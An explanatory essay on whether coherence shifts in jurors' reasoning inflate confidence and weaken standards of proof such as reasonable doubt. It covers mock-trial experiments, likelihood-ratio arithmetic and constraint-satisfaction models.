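# Confidence Inflation and Standards of Proof: Do Coherence Shifts Make Decision Thresholds Too Easy to Meet?

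## What is a standard of proof, and what is a coherence shift?

People who decide a case on conflicting evidence tend to reinterpret that evidence to fit the conclusion they are moving towards, and so become more confident than the evidence warrants. Dan Simon, a professor of law and psychology at the University of Southern California, and several other researchers argue that this weakens any standard of proof that rests on confidence, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) described how people skew facts and premises towards "inflated support for the chosen decision", and argued that trial doctrine rests on misconceptions about human thinking that lead to systematic legal errors.

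### The three standards

A standard of proof is the rule for how strong the proof of a claim must be before the fact-finder (the juror or judge who decides what happened in a case) may accept it. US law has three main standards. Chief Justice Burger placed them along a continuum in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), in which the US Supreme Court decided how strong a case Texas needed to confine Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely. Borrowing from an earlier opinion, Burger wrote that a standard of proof instructs the fact-finder about "the degree of confidence our society thinks he should have" in factual conclusions. It also divides the risk of error between the two sides.

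Preponderance of the evidence is the ordinary civil standard, and a claim meets it if it is more likely true than not. According to Engel's *Preponderance of the Evidence versus Intime Conviction* (2008), judges in Pennsylvania tell jurors to picture a balance scale and to find for the plaintiff if it tips even slightly toward the plaintiff. Chief Justice Burger justified this low standard on the grounds that society has little stake in who wins a private dispute over money, so the parties can share the risk of a mistake about equally.

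Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard, which courts use for allegations of fraud, for deportation and for stripping people of citizenship. The Court also required it in Addington's case. Burger feared that under the preponderance standard a jury might commit someone over a few isolated episodes of odd behaviour. He also feared that the criminal standard would keep many patients from treatment they badly needed, because psychiatric diagnosis is rarely certain.

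Common-law systems require proof beyond reasonable doubt for a criminal conviction. According to Burger, society takes on almost all the risk of error under this standard. Pennsylvania judges tell jurors that they must be as convinced of guilt as they would be about an important matter in their own lives on which they would act "with confidence and without restraint or hesitation". The US Supreme Court has described the standard as a "subjective state of near certitude".

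Scholars who interpret standards of proof as probabilities favour thresholds above 50% for preponderance of the evidence, perhaps 75 to 80% for clear and convincing evidence, and something like 95% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). Courts usually decline to put a number on reasonable doubt. The official commentary on Pennsylvania's instructions compares it to a room at 75 degrees, where people can feel the warmth but nobody can point to the 75th degree. Massachusetts's highest court held in 1850 that even a strong probability of guilt was insufficient without "moral certainty", and Engel found that this was still the law in 2008, despite scholars' calls for a figure. Jurors therefore have to supply their own thresholds, which differ widely.

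The standard of proof is more explicitly subjective in France and Germany. According to Engel, courts there apply the same standard in civil and criminal cases, which is that the judge must be personally convinced that the facts are true. If confidence doesn't reliably track evidence, the problem would affect those courts at least as much as American juries.

### Where a threshold comes from

The usual derivation starts from the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a false conviction costs C1 and a false acquittal costs C2, in any unit, and let p be the probability of guilt on the evidence. Convicting is a mistake only if the defendant is innocent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Acquitting is a mistake only if he is guilty, so its expected cost is p × C2. Conviction is the better choice when

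(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2,

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people go free than that one innocent person suffer. If we take his maxim to mean that a false conviction is 10 times as bad as a false acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. A threshold of 95% implies that a false conviction is 19 times as bad.

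The derivation leaves out the benefits of correct verdicts, but including them doesn't change the form of the formula. C1 then stands for the whole difference in value between acquitting and convicting an innocent person, and C2 for the whole difference between convicting and acquitting a guilty one. A mistaken murder conviction does more harm than a mistaken conviction for petty theft, and legal scholars disagree about whether the threshold should therefore vary with the charge.

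According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mix of errors a court makes depends on which defendants come to trial, so treating a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal does not mean there will be ten false acquittals for every false conviction. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 defendants have a 95% probability of guilt and the other 100 have a 20% probability. A court with a 91% threshold convicts the 900, of whom about 45 are innocent, and acquits the 100, of whom about 20 are guilty. It makes more than twice as many false convictions as false acquittals, even though it applies the rule correctly in every case.

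All of this assumes that the court uses the warranted probability for p, meaning the probability that the evidence supports when each item keeps its proper weight. Fact-finders can't measure that probability, so they have to go by how sure they feel.

### Probability, confidence and calibration

Experiments on verdicts measure how sure people are in two senses: the probability they assign to the defendant's guilt, and their confidence that their verdict is right, whether they convict or acquit. In the experiments reported in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (Simon, Pham and colleagues, 2001), students played a judge and then rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence that they had reached the best possible verdict. A juror who puts the probability of guilt at 3% and acquits may well choose the top rating on such a scale.

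Engel and his co-workers asked subjects in the German city of Erfurt how confident they were in their verdict and how probable they thought guilt was. As one would expect, subjects who acquitted were most confident when they thought guilt improbable, and subjects who convicted were most confident when they thought it probable. Some subjects acquitted even though they put the probability of guilt above 50%, and all of them had been given the reasonable-doubt instruction. A juror in that position can think the defendant probably did it and still be quite sure that acquittal is the correct verdict. To judge whether people crossed the threshold for conviction too easily, one therefore needs to know how probable those who convicted thought guilt was, not just how confident they were in their verdicts.

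Calibration is the match between the probabilities people assign to claims and how often those claims are true. If people are well calibrated, the claims they hold at 90% turn out true 90% of the time. Calibration can't be judged from a single verdict, because a well-calibrated juror who is 95% sure of guilt in each conviction will still be wrong in about one in twenty. A well-calibrated juror may also be unable to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. If 80% of defendants are guilty, a juror who ignores the evidence and says "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is hard to check in court because trials seldom end with independent proof of what happened.

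### Likelihood ratios

How much should one item of evidence move a fact-finder? The standard measure is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the item is if the claim is true than if it is false. It works together with odds, which are another way of writing a probability (80% is odds of 4 to 1). Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, then takes a simple form:

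odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a defendant's blood matches blood found at a crime scene. If he left the blood, a match was practically certain, and if he did not, there was a 5% chance of a match by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If the probability that the blood was his was 1% before the test, the odds were 1 to 99. The match raises them to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. Many people who hear of a 5% chance of coincidence wrongly conclude that there is a 95% probability the blood was his, a mistake known as the prosecutor's fallacy.

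Suppose an eyewitness also places the defendant at the scene, and that she would do so 80% of the time if he left the blood and 20% of the time if he did not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 80 to 99, a probability of about 45%. We can multiply like this only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. If the witness had heard about the blood match before she picked him out, her testimony would add less.

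If the pieces of evidence are independent, their order does not affect the result, and the strength of the rest of the case does not affect the witness's ratio. Her testimony changes the odds by a factor of 4 whether a juror already leans towards guilt or towards innocence.

### Coherence shifts

In practice, people seem to change how much weight they give a witness. A coherence shift is a change in how someone rates the evidence that makes their ratings fit the conclusion they are reaching. Psychologists usually explain these shifts by constraint satisfaction, a model in which ratings of the evidence and conclusions adjust to one another until they fit together as well as possible.

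An experiment in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) shows how researchers look for a coherence shift. The researchers recruited 334 people online and first gave them a series of unrelated stories. In one, a woman called Wendy identified the person who had left flowers on a colleague's desk, and participants rated, from −5 to +5, how far they agreed that her identification made it likely that the person was Dale. After some word puzzles, they read about a murdered security guard and a suspect, Tim O'Reilly, whom a technician had identified as the person hurrying out of the bookkeeper's office. They gave a verdict (36% convicted) and then rated the same kind of statement about the technician and O'Reilly.

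An identification after a brief sighting is much the same evidence in both stories. Yet across the factual items overall, those who convicted now rated the evidence as more incriminating than they had at first, and those who acquitted rated it as less so. The change of setting, from flowers to murder, cannot easily explain these opposite shifts, though it might have moved everyone's ratings in the same direction.

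Engel reproduces the average ratings from another of Simon's mock criminal trials, on the same −5 to +5 scale. People who went on to convict and people who went on to acquit started with fairly similar opinions. Among those who convicted, ratings of the exculpating evidence fell from 1.18 to −0.94, while ratings of the incriminating evidence rose from 1.47 to 1.90. Among those who acquitted, ratings of the exculpating evidence rose from 1.04 to 1.57, and ratings of the incriminating evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.02.

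Some of this movement might be rational. If a witness has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the rest of the case leaves the odds of guilt even, the probability that she picked out the right man is 80%. If the rest of the case already puts the odds of guilt at 4 to 1, that probability rises to 94%, although her likelihood ratio is still 4. A participant who agrees more strongly, after reading the whole file, that the technician probably saw O'Reilly may be reporting this probability rather than the likelihood ratio, so higher ratings among convicters do not by themselves prove a mistake.

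Other results are harder to excuse in this way. Read and colleagues also asked about general beliefs, for instance whether people who identify someone they have seen once or twice are usually accurate. These beliefs shifted towards the verdict as well, though less than the factual ratings did. One invented case, in which nobody ever learns who the killer was, gives no reason to revise an opinion about eyewitnesses at large. (The same researchers found no such shift in beliefs when the question was whether a dating couple would stay together, so the effect is not universal.)

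A civil case that Simon and the psychologist Keith Holyoak devised in 1999 provides similar evidence. In the case, a company sues an investor for libel over a message he posted online. Participants gave opinions on two unrelated questions: whether the message had caused the company's collapse, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, report that the correlation between the answers was −0.30 before participants read the case and 0.53 afterwards. After reading it, people who took the company's side on one question tended to take it on the other. When the experimenters changed the information behind a single argument, ratings of the unrelated arguments moved too.

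A coherence shift can occur before a person reaches a verdict. Simon, Pham and their co-workers reused the libel case and told students to hold off deciding until another judge had ruled. The students' ratings had already shifted by then, and ratings shifted even among students told only to memorise or understand the case. This is why the definition includes the conclusion a person is still reaching. A juror's view of the evidence may already have shifted, even if the juror sincerely tries to keep an open mind until the end. Simon and Read report that the participants whose ratings shifted most were also the most confident in their conclusions.

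## Why might rising confidence weaken a standard of proof?

If fact-finders apply a standard of proof by convicting once they are confident enough, coherence shifts may lead some of them to convict on evidence that doesn't justify it, as Simon argued in 2004. He called his account of legal decisions a "third view" because legal scholars had argued over two others for more than a century. Rationalists held that judges and jurors reason from the facts and the law to a conclusion, while their critics held, roughly, that the conclusion comes before the reasons. Simon argued that facts and conclusions shape each other at the same time.

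With some help from his later writing, the argument goes like this:

1. Fact-finders apply the reasonable-doubt standard by asking themselves how confident they are that the defendant is guilty.
2. While they are deciding, the evidence affects which verdict they lean towards, and that leaning affects how they see the evidence.
3. The evidence therefore comes to look more one-sided than it did when they considered each item separately.
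4. The more one-sided the evidence looks, the more confident they become.
5. So they can become confident enough to convict on evidence that, properly weighed, falls short of the standard.

Simon (2012), in *More Problems with Criminal Trials*, gives reasons to think that the standard depends on jurors' confidence. Most commentators take reasonable doubt to describe the fact-finder's state of mind. Some of them want jurors to compare the probability of guilt with a numerical threshold. Courts more often ask how firmly jurors believe the case against the defendant, using phrases such as "firmly convinced" or "an abiding conviction", and Simon thinks this amounts to something like a measure of confidence. The philosopher Larry Laudan takes the minority view that the standard should describe the evidence itself. Even if Laudan is right about what the law should ask, a juror who hears "firmly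 convinced" will probably judge by how confident they feel.

The timing of the shift also matters, and students in the libel experiments had already shifted while they were still waiting to decide. Leon Festinger, the psychologist behind the theory of cognitive dissonance, held instead that people weigh their options impartially until they decide, and only then start to favour the option they chose, as Simon and Holyoak recount in *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (2002). If he were right, a juror would have to reach the threshold on a fair reading of the evidence, and extra confidence after the verdict would not harm the defendant.

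The causal link between shifts and confidence is less certain, because the evidence for it is correlational. Someone who feels sure of the verdict early on might adjust the ratings to match, so the confidence would cause the shift. Simon and Read add that network models of the process predict people's confidence ratings very well, which fits the theory but doesn't show whether the shifts cause the confidence or the reverse.

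Simon restated the worry in *Thin empirics*, a reply to Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, legal scholars who favour judging the evidence as a whole. He argued that judging this way can lead a fact-finder to dismiss evidence that would otherwise raise a valid doubt, and can turn hesitation into firm belief in guilt. This is especially awkward for the criminal standard, which protects defendants by having jurors consider whether they have a doubt, because a juror who is moving towards conviction tends to give less weight to evidence that would raise one.

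### How the network settles

Constraint satisfaction offers an explanation of why leaning towards a verdict could change how the evidence looks. It treats each item of evidence and each possible verdict as a node in a network. Every node has an activation, a number that represents how strongly the person holds that belief. In Simon and Read's simulations it runs from −1 to 1. Positive links join nodes that go together, such as an eyewitness identification and a guilty verdict. Negative links join nodes that conflict, such as "guilty" and "not guilty". Two otherwise unrelated items also go together in this sense if they favour the same verdict.

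Take a case with an identification on one side and an alibi on the other. At first the juror finds both fairly believable. The identification raises the activation of "guilty", the alibi raises the activation of "not guilty", and the two verdicts push each other down. Suppose that "guilty" is slightly ahead, perhaps because the juror heard the eyewitness first. Links work in both directions, so "guilty" now sends activation back to the identification and strengthens it. Meanwhile "not guilty" is losing strength and gives the alibi less support. The stronger identification then raises "guilty" further, the weaker alibi does less to hold it back, and the cycle repeats until another round would change nothing. (In the model all of this happens in parallel.)

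The network settles where coherence is as high as the links allow. Simon and Read measure coherence with a formula that the physicist John Hopfield proposed in the 1980s, with its sign reversed:

coherence = ½ × the sum, over all i and j, of w(i,j) × a(i) × a(j).

Here a(i) and a(j) are the activations of two nodes, and w(i,j) is the weight of the link between them, which is positive or negative. The sum is halved because it counts every pair twice.

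In the example, suppose each positive link has a weight of 1 and the link between the verdicts has a weight of −1. Suppose also that the identification and the alibi both start at 0.5, "guilty" at 0.2 and "not guilty" at 0.1. Coherence is then (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.1) − (0.2 × 0.1), or 0.13. If the identification then rises to 0.9, the alibi falls to −0.2, "guilty" rises to 0.9 and "not guilty" falls to −0.8, coherence becomes 0.81 + 0.16 + 0.72, or 1.69. These activations are invented, but they show that coherence can rise thirteenfold without the juror learning anything new.

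Simon and Read think the process is usually useful. Their simplest example is reading a smudged three-letter noun whose first and last letters could each be B or D and whose middle letter could be E or F. Only one of the eight possible combinations, "bed", is an English word, so the reader sees B, E and D. Using the word to identify the letters works here because the reader's knowledge of which words exist is independent of the marks on the page. A verdict usually has no such independent support. A juror who leans towards guilt because of the identification, and then trusts the identification more because the defendant seems guilty, has counted the same evidence twice.

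Simon and Read's general theory, which builds on this mechanism, also covers confirmation bias, the halo effect, hindsight bias and motivated reasoning. They describe coherence as neutral because the network finds the conclusion that fits best, whether or not all its inputs should count. The result is biased when the network contains something wrong, irrelevant or too heavily weighted. One of the norms they use to identify bias is that reasoning should run only from evidence to conclusion. A two-way network is designed to let influence run from conclusion to evidence as well, so it violates this norm.

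Simon and Read illustrate this with the case of Debbie Miller, an invented student accused of cheating in an exam. In one experiment, half of the participants learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother. In another, half learned that rampant cheating was hurting the university and other students. Simon and Read then built a network for each version. In the version with the dead brother, "did not cheat" settled at an activation of 0.72 and "cheated" at 0.45, while the facts in Miller's favour settled slightly higher than those against her (0.55 and 0.47). In the version with rampant cheating, "cheated" settled at 0.80 and "did not cheat" at 0.31, and the facts against her settled higher than those in her favour (0.58 and 0.43). The activations correlated at 0.68 with participants' average ratings.

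The death of a student's brother has no bearing on whether she cheated, though widespread cheating has some. Sympathy alone was enough to change how people interpreted the facts. The match between the network and the ratings is decent evidence that the model captures the pattern of people's answers, but an activation of 0.72 isn't a 72% probability, and nothing in the network determines what probability a juror should hold.

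The theory also predicts that a conclusion will distort weak or ambivalent beliefs more than firm, unambiguous ones. We should therefore expect more inflation in a case built on shaky identifications and disputed motives than in one that rests on clear video footage. Simon and Read also think the process is mostly automatic and hard to stop, so telling jurors to be careful may not help much.

### An example in numbers

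Likelihood ratios show how much a shift of a given size would matter. Start from even odds of guilt. That is close to the answer people gave in a survey, which Simon cites, when asked how likely a defendant is to be guilty before they hear any evidence. Suppose there are four independent items of evidence. Two favour guilt, with likelihood ratios of 4, and two favour innocence, with likelihood ratios of 1/4. Multiplying gives

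4 × 4 × ¼ × ¼ = 1,

so the odds stay even and the warranted probability is 50%.

Now suppose that a juror leans towards guilt and gives the incriminating items half as much weight again, and the exculpating items half the weight they deserve. With likelihood ratios, this means raising the first pair to the power 1.5 and the second pair to the power 0.5. Each 4 becomes 8 and each 1/4 becomes 1/2:

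8 × 8 × ½ × ½ = 16.

The odds are now 16 to 1, or 94%. Confidence inflation is 44 percentage points, and the juror has passed the 91% threshold that follows from Blackstone's maxim. A juror who leaned the other way by the same amount would reach odds of 1 to 16, or 6%.

One more incriminating item, with a modest likelihood ratio of 2, raises the warranted probability of guilt to 67%, which is still far too low for a fair-minded juror to convict. The juror who leans towards guilt treats that ratio as about 2.8 and reaches odds of about 45 to 1, or 98%, which exceeds even a 95% threshold.

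The powers of 1.5 and 0.5 are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. With powers of 1.2 and 0.8, the balanced case comes out at 75% and the case with the extra item at 87%, both too low to convict under Blackstone's ratio. The amount of evidence also matters. With four items on each side instead of two, powers of 1.25 and 0.75 are enough to turn a tie into odds of 16 to 1. A long trial with plenty of good evidence on both sides therefore leaves more room for inflation than a short one, even if jurors distort each item less. To know whether Simon's argument describes a serious problem, we would need to know the size of the distortion in likelihood ratios, and ratings on a scale from −5 to +5 don't measure this.

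### Could a higher threshold correct for it?

If jurors are overconfident, perhaps courts could simply demand more confidence. Whether that would work depends on what kind of inflation it is.

Suppose first that jurors exaggerate all the evidence equally, whichever side it favours. If they start from even odds and square every likelihood ratio, their final odds are the square of what they should be. Squaring leaves even odds unchanged and pushes other odds further from even, but it never changes which side they favour. This kind of exaggeration therefore changes no verdict under the 50% threshold used in civil cases, however overconfident the jurors become.

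Exaggeration matters a good deal when the threshold is 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. A juror who squares the warranted odds will reach that threshold when they are only about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%. In principle, the court could easily correct for this by raising the threshold to 19 squared, or 361 to 1. Exactly the same defendants would then be convicted as under a 95% threshold with no exaggeration. The same correction works for any inflation that is a fixed, increasing function of the warranted probability. The court would work out how confident jurors feel when the warranted probability is 95% and require that much confidence.

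Correcting for exaggeration with a stricter threshold is difficult in practice. A threshold of 361 to 1 is 99.7%, and jurors may not be able to tell 99.7% from 95% by how they feel. Stronger exaggeration would make telling such cases apart hopeless. If jurors raised the odds to the fifth power, a case that warranted 80% would feel like 99.9%, and one that warranted 95% would feel like more than 99.9999%. Jurors also differ in how much they exaggerate, so one correction won't fit them all. A stricter standard might also prompt jurors to distort the evidence more to meet it, although Glöckner and Engel found in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?* that stricter instructions still reduced convictions despite coherence shifts.

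When inflation follows an early leaning, a juror's confidence no longer depends only on the warranted probability. In the example above, the same tied evidence led to 94% or 6%, depending on which way the juror leaned. Suppose a stronger case has three items with likelihood ratios of 4 and two with ratios of 1/4, so the warranted probability of guilt is 80%. If the juror leans towards innocence, each 4 shrinks to 2 and each 1/4 to 1/8, and the odds come out at 1 to 8, or 11%. If the juror in the tied case leans towards guilt, the defendant with the weaker case against him looks 94% likely to be guilty, and the one with the stronger case only 11%. Any threshold that acquits the first defendant will also acquit the second. Raising it can prevent some wrongful convictions, but it can't put the two cases back in the right order. The civil standard is no longer safe either, because a leaning can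 move a juror from one side of 50% to the other.

Simon calls the reasonable-doubt standard "merely a sorting mechanism". It sorts defendants by how guilty they seem. He argues that if seeming guilty is only loosely related to being guilty, a high standard will acquit guilty and innocent people alike.

The experiment with Debbie Miller's brother suggests that people's leanings can come from something other than the weight of the evidence. Simon and Read reproduce correlations from the original libel experiment that suggest the same. The case had six points of dispute, and participants gave their opinions on each before they knew about the lawsuit. On five of the six, those opinions had almost no relation to the verdict they later chose, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.14. The exception was whether society benefits from free speech online, at 0.42. Once participants had decided the case,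 their opinions on all six points correlated with the verdict, at between 0.52 and 0.69. Noise may explain part of the gap, because the early questions were about other companies and other people, and each point was measured with a few answers. Still, if leanings simply summed up what people already thought of the separate arguments, we would expect the early opinions to predict the verdicts better than they did.

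The order of the evidence is another possible source. In *The dynamics of reasonable doubt*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Southern California, Scurich (2012) describes an experiment by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo with people waiting to be called for jury duty. They read a civil case one piece at a time and said after each piece which side was ahead. Those leaning towards the plaintiff found the testimony of the victim's grandmother highly informative, but those leaning towards the defendant did not. If the leaning at each stage affects how people interpret the next piece of evidence, the side that gets ahead early has an advantage that the evidence as a whole may not justify.

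### Kahan's simulation

In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016), Yale law professor Dan Kahan simulated how an early advantage of this kind would affect verdicts. Each case has four pieces of evidence for the prosecution, with likelihood ratios drawn at random between 1.05 and 20, and four for the defence, with ratios drawn from the reciprocals of that range. An unbiased fact-finder would multiply all eight ratios together. Kahan's biased fact-finder adjusts each ratio in favour of whichever side is ahead, and does so more the further ahead that side is.

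In one of his tables, eight items of evidence that should cancel out lead to extreme confidence in guilt or innocence, depending only on their order. Far fewer of his 100 simulated cases end up closely balanced than should. He then runs 1,000 sets of 100 cases to see how often the verdicts would be wrong.

With a threshold of 95%, there were many more false convictions than false acquittals. A close case should end in acquittal under the criminal standard, so bias towards innocence doesn't change the verdict, but bias towards guilt may lead to a conviction. Under the preponderance standard, a close case can go wrong in either direction, so Kahan expects the two kinds of error to be equally common.

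This asymmetry is the simulation's most useful result because it doesn't depend on a precise formula for the bias, though it does depend on the mix of cases. With likelihood ratios drawn as Kahan drew them, a fact-finder who weighed the evidence correctly would convict at a 95% threshold in only about 7% of cases, which leaves few chances for false acquittals and many for false convictions. Prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, so real courts probably see a larger share of strong ones, and the imbalance there could be smaller. A "false" conviction here means one that unbiased weighing of the evidence would not have produced, whether or not the defendant committed the crime.

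Kahan's figures for the size of the bias are inconsistent. He measures it in decibans. Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, so one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. His rule adds one deciban of bias for every unit by which the odds rise (from 1:1 to 2:1, then to 3:1, and so on), and he says that the fact-finder overvalues evidence by a factor of 2 when the odds reach 10:1. But going from 1:1 to 10:1 takes nine steps, and nine decibans is a factor of about 8, while the rule reaches a factor of 2 at odds of 4:1.

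Taken literally, the rule soon gives extreme results. Suppose a fact-finder starts at even odds and hears two incriminating items, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first takes the odds to 4:1. The bias then doubles the second item's ratio to 8, which takes the odds to 32:1. The third item is exculpating, with a ratio of 1/4, but at 32:1 the bias is 31 decibans, a factor of more than 1,200. If the rule applies to this item too, the fact-finder would treat evidence of innocence as strong evidence of guilt. No experiment described so far has found an effect this extreme, though people do discount evidence that doesn't suit them. Either the rule or the factor of 2 must be misstated, and with the milder version the bias would build up more slowly.

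Kahan says that the numbers are "ginned up" for illustration and that nobody knows what they should be, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many innocent people juries convict. It does show that if early leanings distort how jurors interpret later evidence, a high threshold makes the distortion more dangerous for defendants than for the prosecution, at least when most cases are close or weak.

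### Three ways to convict on too little evidence

In Simon's argument, the juror keeps the threshold where it should be, but the juror's inflated belief in guilt rises past it. Jurors might also convict too easily for other reasons, which call for different remedies. Three jurors might all vote to convict the defendant whose warranted probability of guilt was 67%, each for a different reason. The first thinks the probability is 98% and requires 95%. The second thinks it is 67% but has come to feel that 65% is enough in a case like this. The third also thinks it is 67% and would say, if asked, that a conviction needs 95%, but votes guilty anyway. Better weighing of the evidence would help only the first juror, because the other two have already weighed it correctly.

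Scurich's dissertation is about thresholds that move. He imagines a firm that lets staff bring umbrellas to work only when there is a "significant likelihood" of rain. If the forecast is 60%, he suspects most people will ask whether 60% is significant rather than compare it with a figure they chose beforehand. Jurors might likewise hear the evidence first and then decide whether the remaining doubt is reasonable. They could then avoid an uncomfortable close call by lowering the threshold as the evidence of guilt mounts.

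To test this, he gave 156 people a rape case based on a real Californian trial. After each of eight pieces of evidence, they stated the probability of guilt, gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. At each stage, he used these answers to estimate the implied threshold, the probability of guilt at which people were as likely to convict as to acquit. The threshold fell from 89% to 71% over the first five pieces, which pointed to guilt, and rose to 79% over the last three, which came from the defence. In a second study, with 113 people and a DNA match added to the case, the threshold fell from 84% to 60% and then rose to 66%.

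These shifts are large, but careless or noisy ratings could produce some of them even if every juror's threshold stayed fixed. Early in the trial, most people think guilt is unlikely, so someone who reports 75% has probably overstated her real opinion. Fewer of the people who report 75% will therefore convict, which makes the estimated threshold too high. As the average probability rises, this error shrinks and can eventually reverse, so the estimate would fall.

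Other findings are mixed. Scurich describes a study by Fred Phillips in which people played an auditor who had to report any "significant doubt" about a company's survival. Before deciding, those who went on to report the company and those who did not set the same threshold for "significant". Afterwards, those who had reported it set a lower threshold than those who had not. Phillips concluded that people adjust the threshold after deciding, to justify their decision. Scurich objects that the threshold people state may not be the one they used. Johnson (2025), in *Beyond All Possible Doubt?*, expected the charge, the sentence and the strength of the evidence to raise mock jurors' thresholds by making them worry more about convicting an innocent person. None of them did, and Johnson suggests that a juror's threshold may be a stable trait. Some lowering of thresholds is plausible, but its size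 is uncertain.

Jurors may also fail to apply the threshold at all, sometimes because they misunderstand it. Simon cites a survey in which almost a quarter of Florida jurors, after hearing the judge's instructions, thought they should convict if the evidence for each side was equally reasonable. Even the civil standard requires more than that, and these jurors could convict without distorting their view of the evidence. Simon also cites a field study of more than 300 criminal trials, in which 17% of the juries that considered the evidence of guilt weak still convicted. The jurors rated the evidence on a seven-point scale, and a low score isn't a probability, so we can't tell exactly how far below the standard these juries were. But inflated belief is a poor explanation for these convictions, because the jurors themselves rated the evidence as weak.

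## Do people become too confident in ambiguous cases?

The main evidence that people become too confident in ambiguous cases comes from mock trials in which participants split almost evenly over the verdict, yet most felt sure their own verdict was right. Simon and Holyoak based the first of these trials on a libel case in which a software company blames its collapse on an investor's online message.

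### The libel case

In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave the case to 54 students in Los Angeles. Each side made six arguments, each with a direct counterargument from the other side. Six students changed sides between a preliminary leaning and the final verdict, and Holyoak and Simon analysed them separately. Of the other 48, 26 found for the company and 22 for the investor. Three-quarters rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on the five-point scale, and only 5% chose 1 or 2.

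Holyoak and Simon also simulated a single reader of the case with a constraint satisfaction network. At first the reader had only weak opinions, with activations between −0.28 and 0.18, and the strongest was a mild objection to regulating the internet. After they added links from the arguments to the two verdicts, the verdict for the investor settled at 0.92, and the simulated reader accepted all of his arguments and rejected all of the company's. Because the updating was partly random, another run could end with the opposite verdict and the opposite view of every argument. If people reason like this, their confidence in a verdict is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for it.

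In another experiment, Holyoak and Simon varied the investor's past. Of 64 students, half read that he had a history of harming and libelling companies, and half read that he had a history of constructive criticism. The company won 78% of the verdicts in the first group and only 28% in the second. Ratings of other arguments also shifted, but some of that shift is reasonable, since a man who has libelled companies before is more likely to have posted a false message this time. His past has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper or whether society should regulate online speech, and the groups did not differ significantly on those two points (p = 0.12 and p = 0.28). A statistical model in which the effect spread through the verdict fit the full set of answers better than models in which the investor's past only damaged his credibility. Even so, this experiment gives weaker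 evidence of spread to irrelevant points than to relevant ones.

The students also misremembered their initial views. Holyoak and Simon scored each student's support for the company from −5 to +5. Before the case, those who would later find for the company averaged −0.10 and those who would find for the investor averaged −0.34. About half an hour later, the two groups remembered their ratings as averaging 0.16 and −0.81, a difference about four times the real one. A juror who thinks she has always seen the evidence this way has little reason to suspect that she is more confident than it justifies.

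One objection to the 1999 results was that asking students for a preliminary leaning might itself have pushed them into a decision. Simon and colleagues tested this in the first of three further experiments in 2001. They asked half of the students for their leaning before they rated the arguments and the other half afterwards, and the order made no difference to the shift. The table gives the results of all three experiments. The "gap" is the difference in average support for the company's arguments between students who found for the company and students who found for the investor.

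| Students' first task | Students analysed | Verdicts for company / investor | Final confidence of 3 or more | Gap before the case | Gap before the verdict | Gap after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the case but delay deciding | 47 | 49% / 51% | 93% | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the case | 120 | 56% / 44% | 88% | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Delay deciding, await more information, or prepare to explain the case | 157 | 58% / 42% | 91% | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

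In each experiment, at least 70% of the growth in the gap came before the final verdict. Another 25 students filled in the first questionnaire twice without seeing the case, and their answers didn't shift, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result.

The gap before the case shows that some students already leaned towards one side. In the first experiment, this early gap was almost a third of the final gap. In the third, it was too small to distinguish from chance, yet the final gap was nearly as large as in the first. Different starting opinions therefore explain part of the disagreement between the two groups, but probably not most of it.

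### The theft case and other trials

Half of the disputes in the libel case are about law or policy, where two people can disagree without either making a mistake. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* (Simon, Snow and Read, 2004) used a criminal case to study a question of fact. An employee called Jason Wells is accused of stealing money from his company's safe. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) describes the evidence in its German version of the case. The thief used the regular access code, which only a few people had. An eyewitness reported seeing the defendant at the scene, and someone saw a car there of the same uncommon type he drove. In his favour, a witness saw him shortly after the theft in a place that would have been hard to reach so quickly.

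In Study 1, Simon, Snow and Read varied the strength of the evidence. This changed how many people convicted, but the pattern of coherence shifts stayed the same, as it did when they varied the standard of proof. If confidence depends on the shift, people who convict on weaker evidence may feel about as sure as people who convict on stronger evidence. That would be a serious problem for any standard based on confidence, although similar patterns of ratings don't guarantee similar confidence.

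Study 3 found similar shifts among people with different attitudes, so the effect doesn't seem to be limited to people with a particular outlook. In Study 4, participants who changed their preferred verdict also changed their view of the facts to match. The six students who changed sides in the 1999 libel experiment did not do this consistently. Three of them switched from favouring the company to favouring the investor but still rated the arguments in the company's favour, though six people are too few to tell us much.

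Study 5 is the most useful of these for separating cause from effect. When people choose their own verdicts, those who convict may have believed the incriminating evidence more to begin with. Simon, Snow and Read instead assigned participants a verdict, which strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. This is good evidence that a conclusion can change how people see the facts. However, participants might have defended their assigned verdict as a lawyer defends a client, and jurors have no assigned side.

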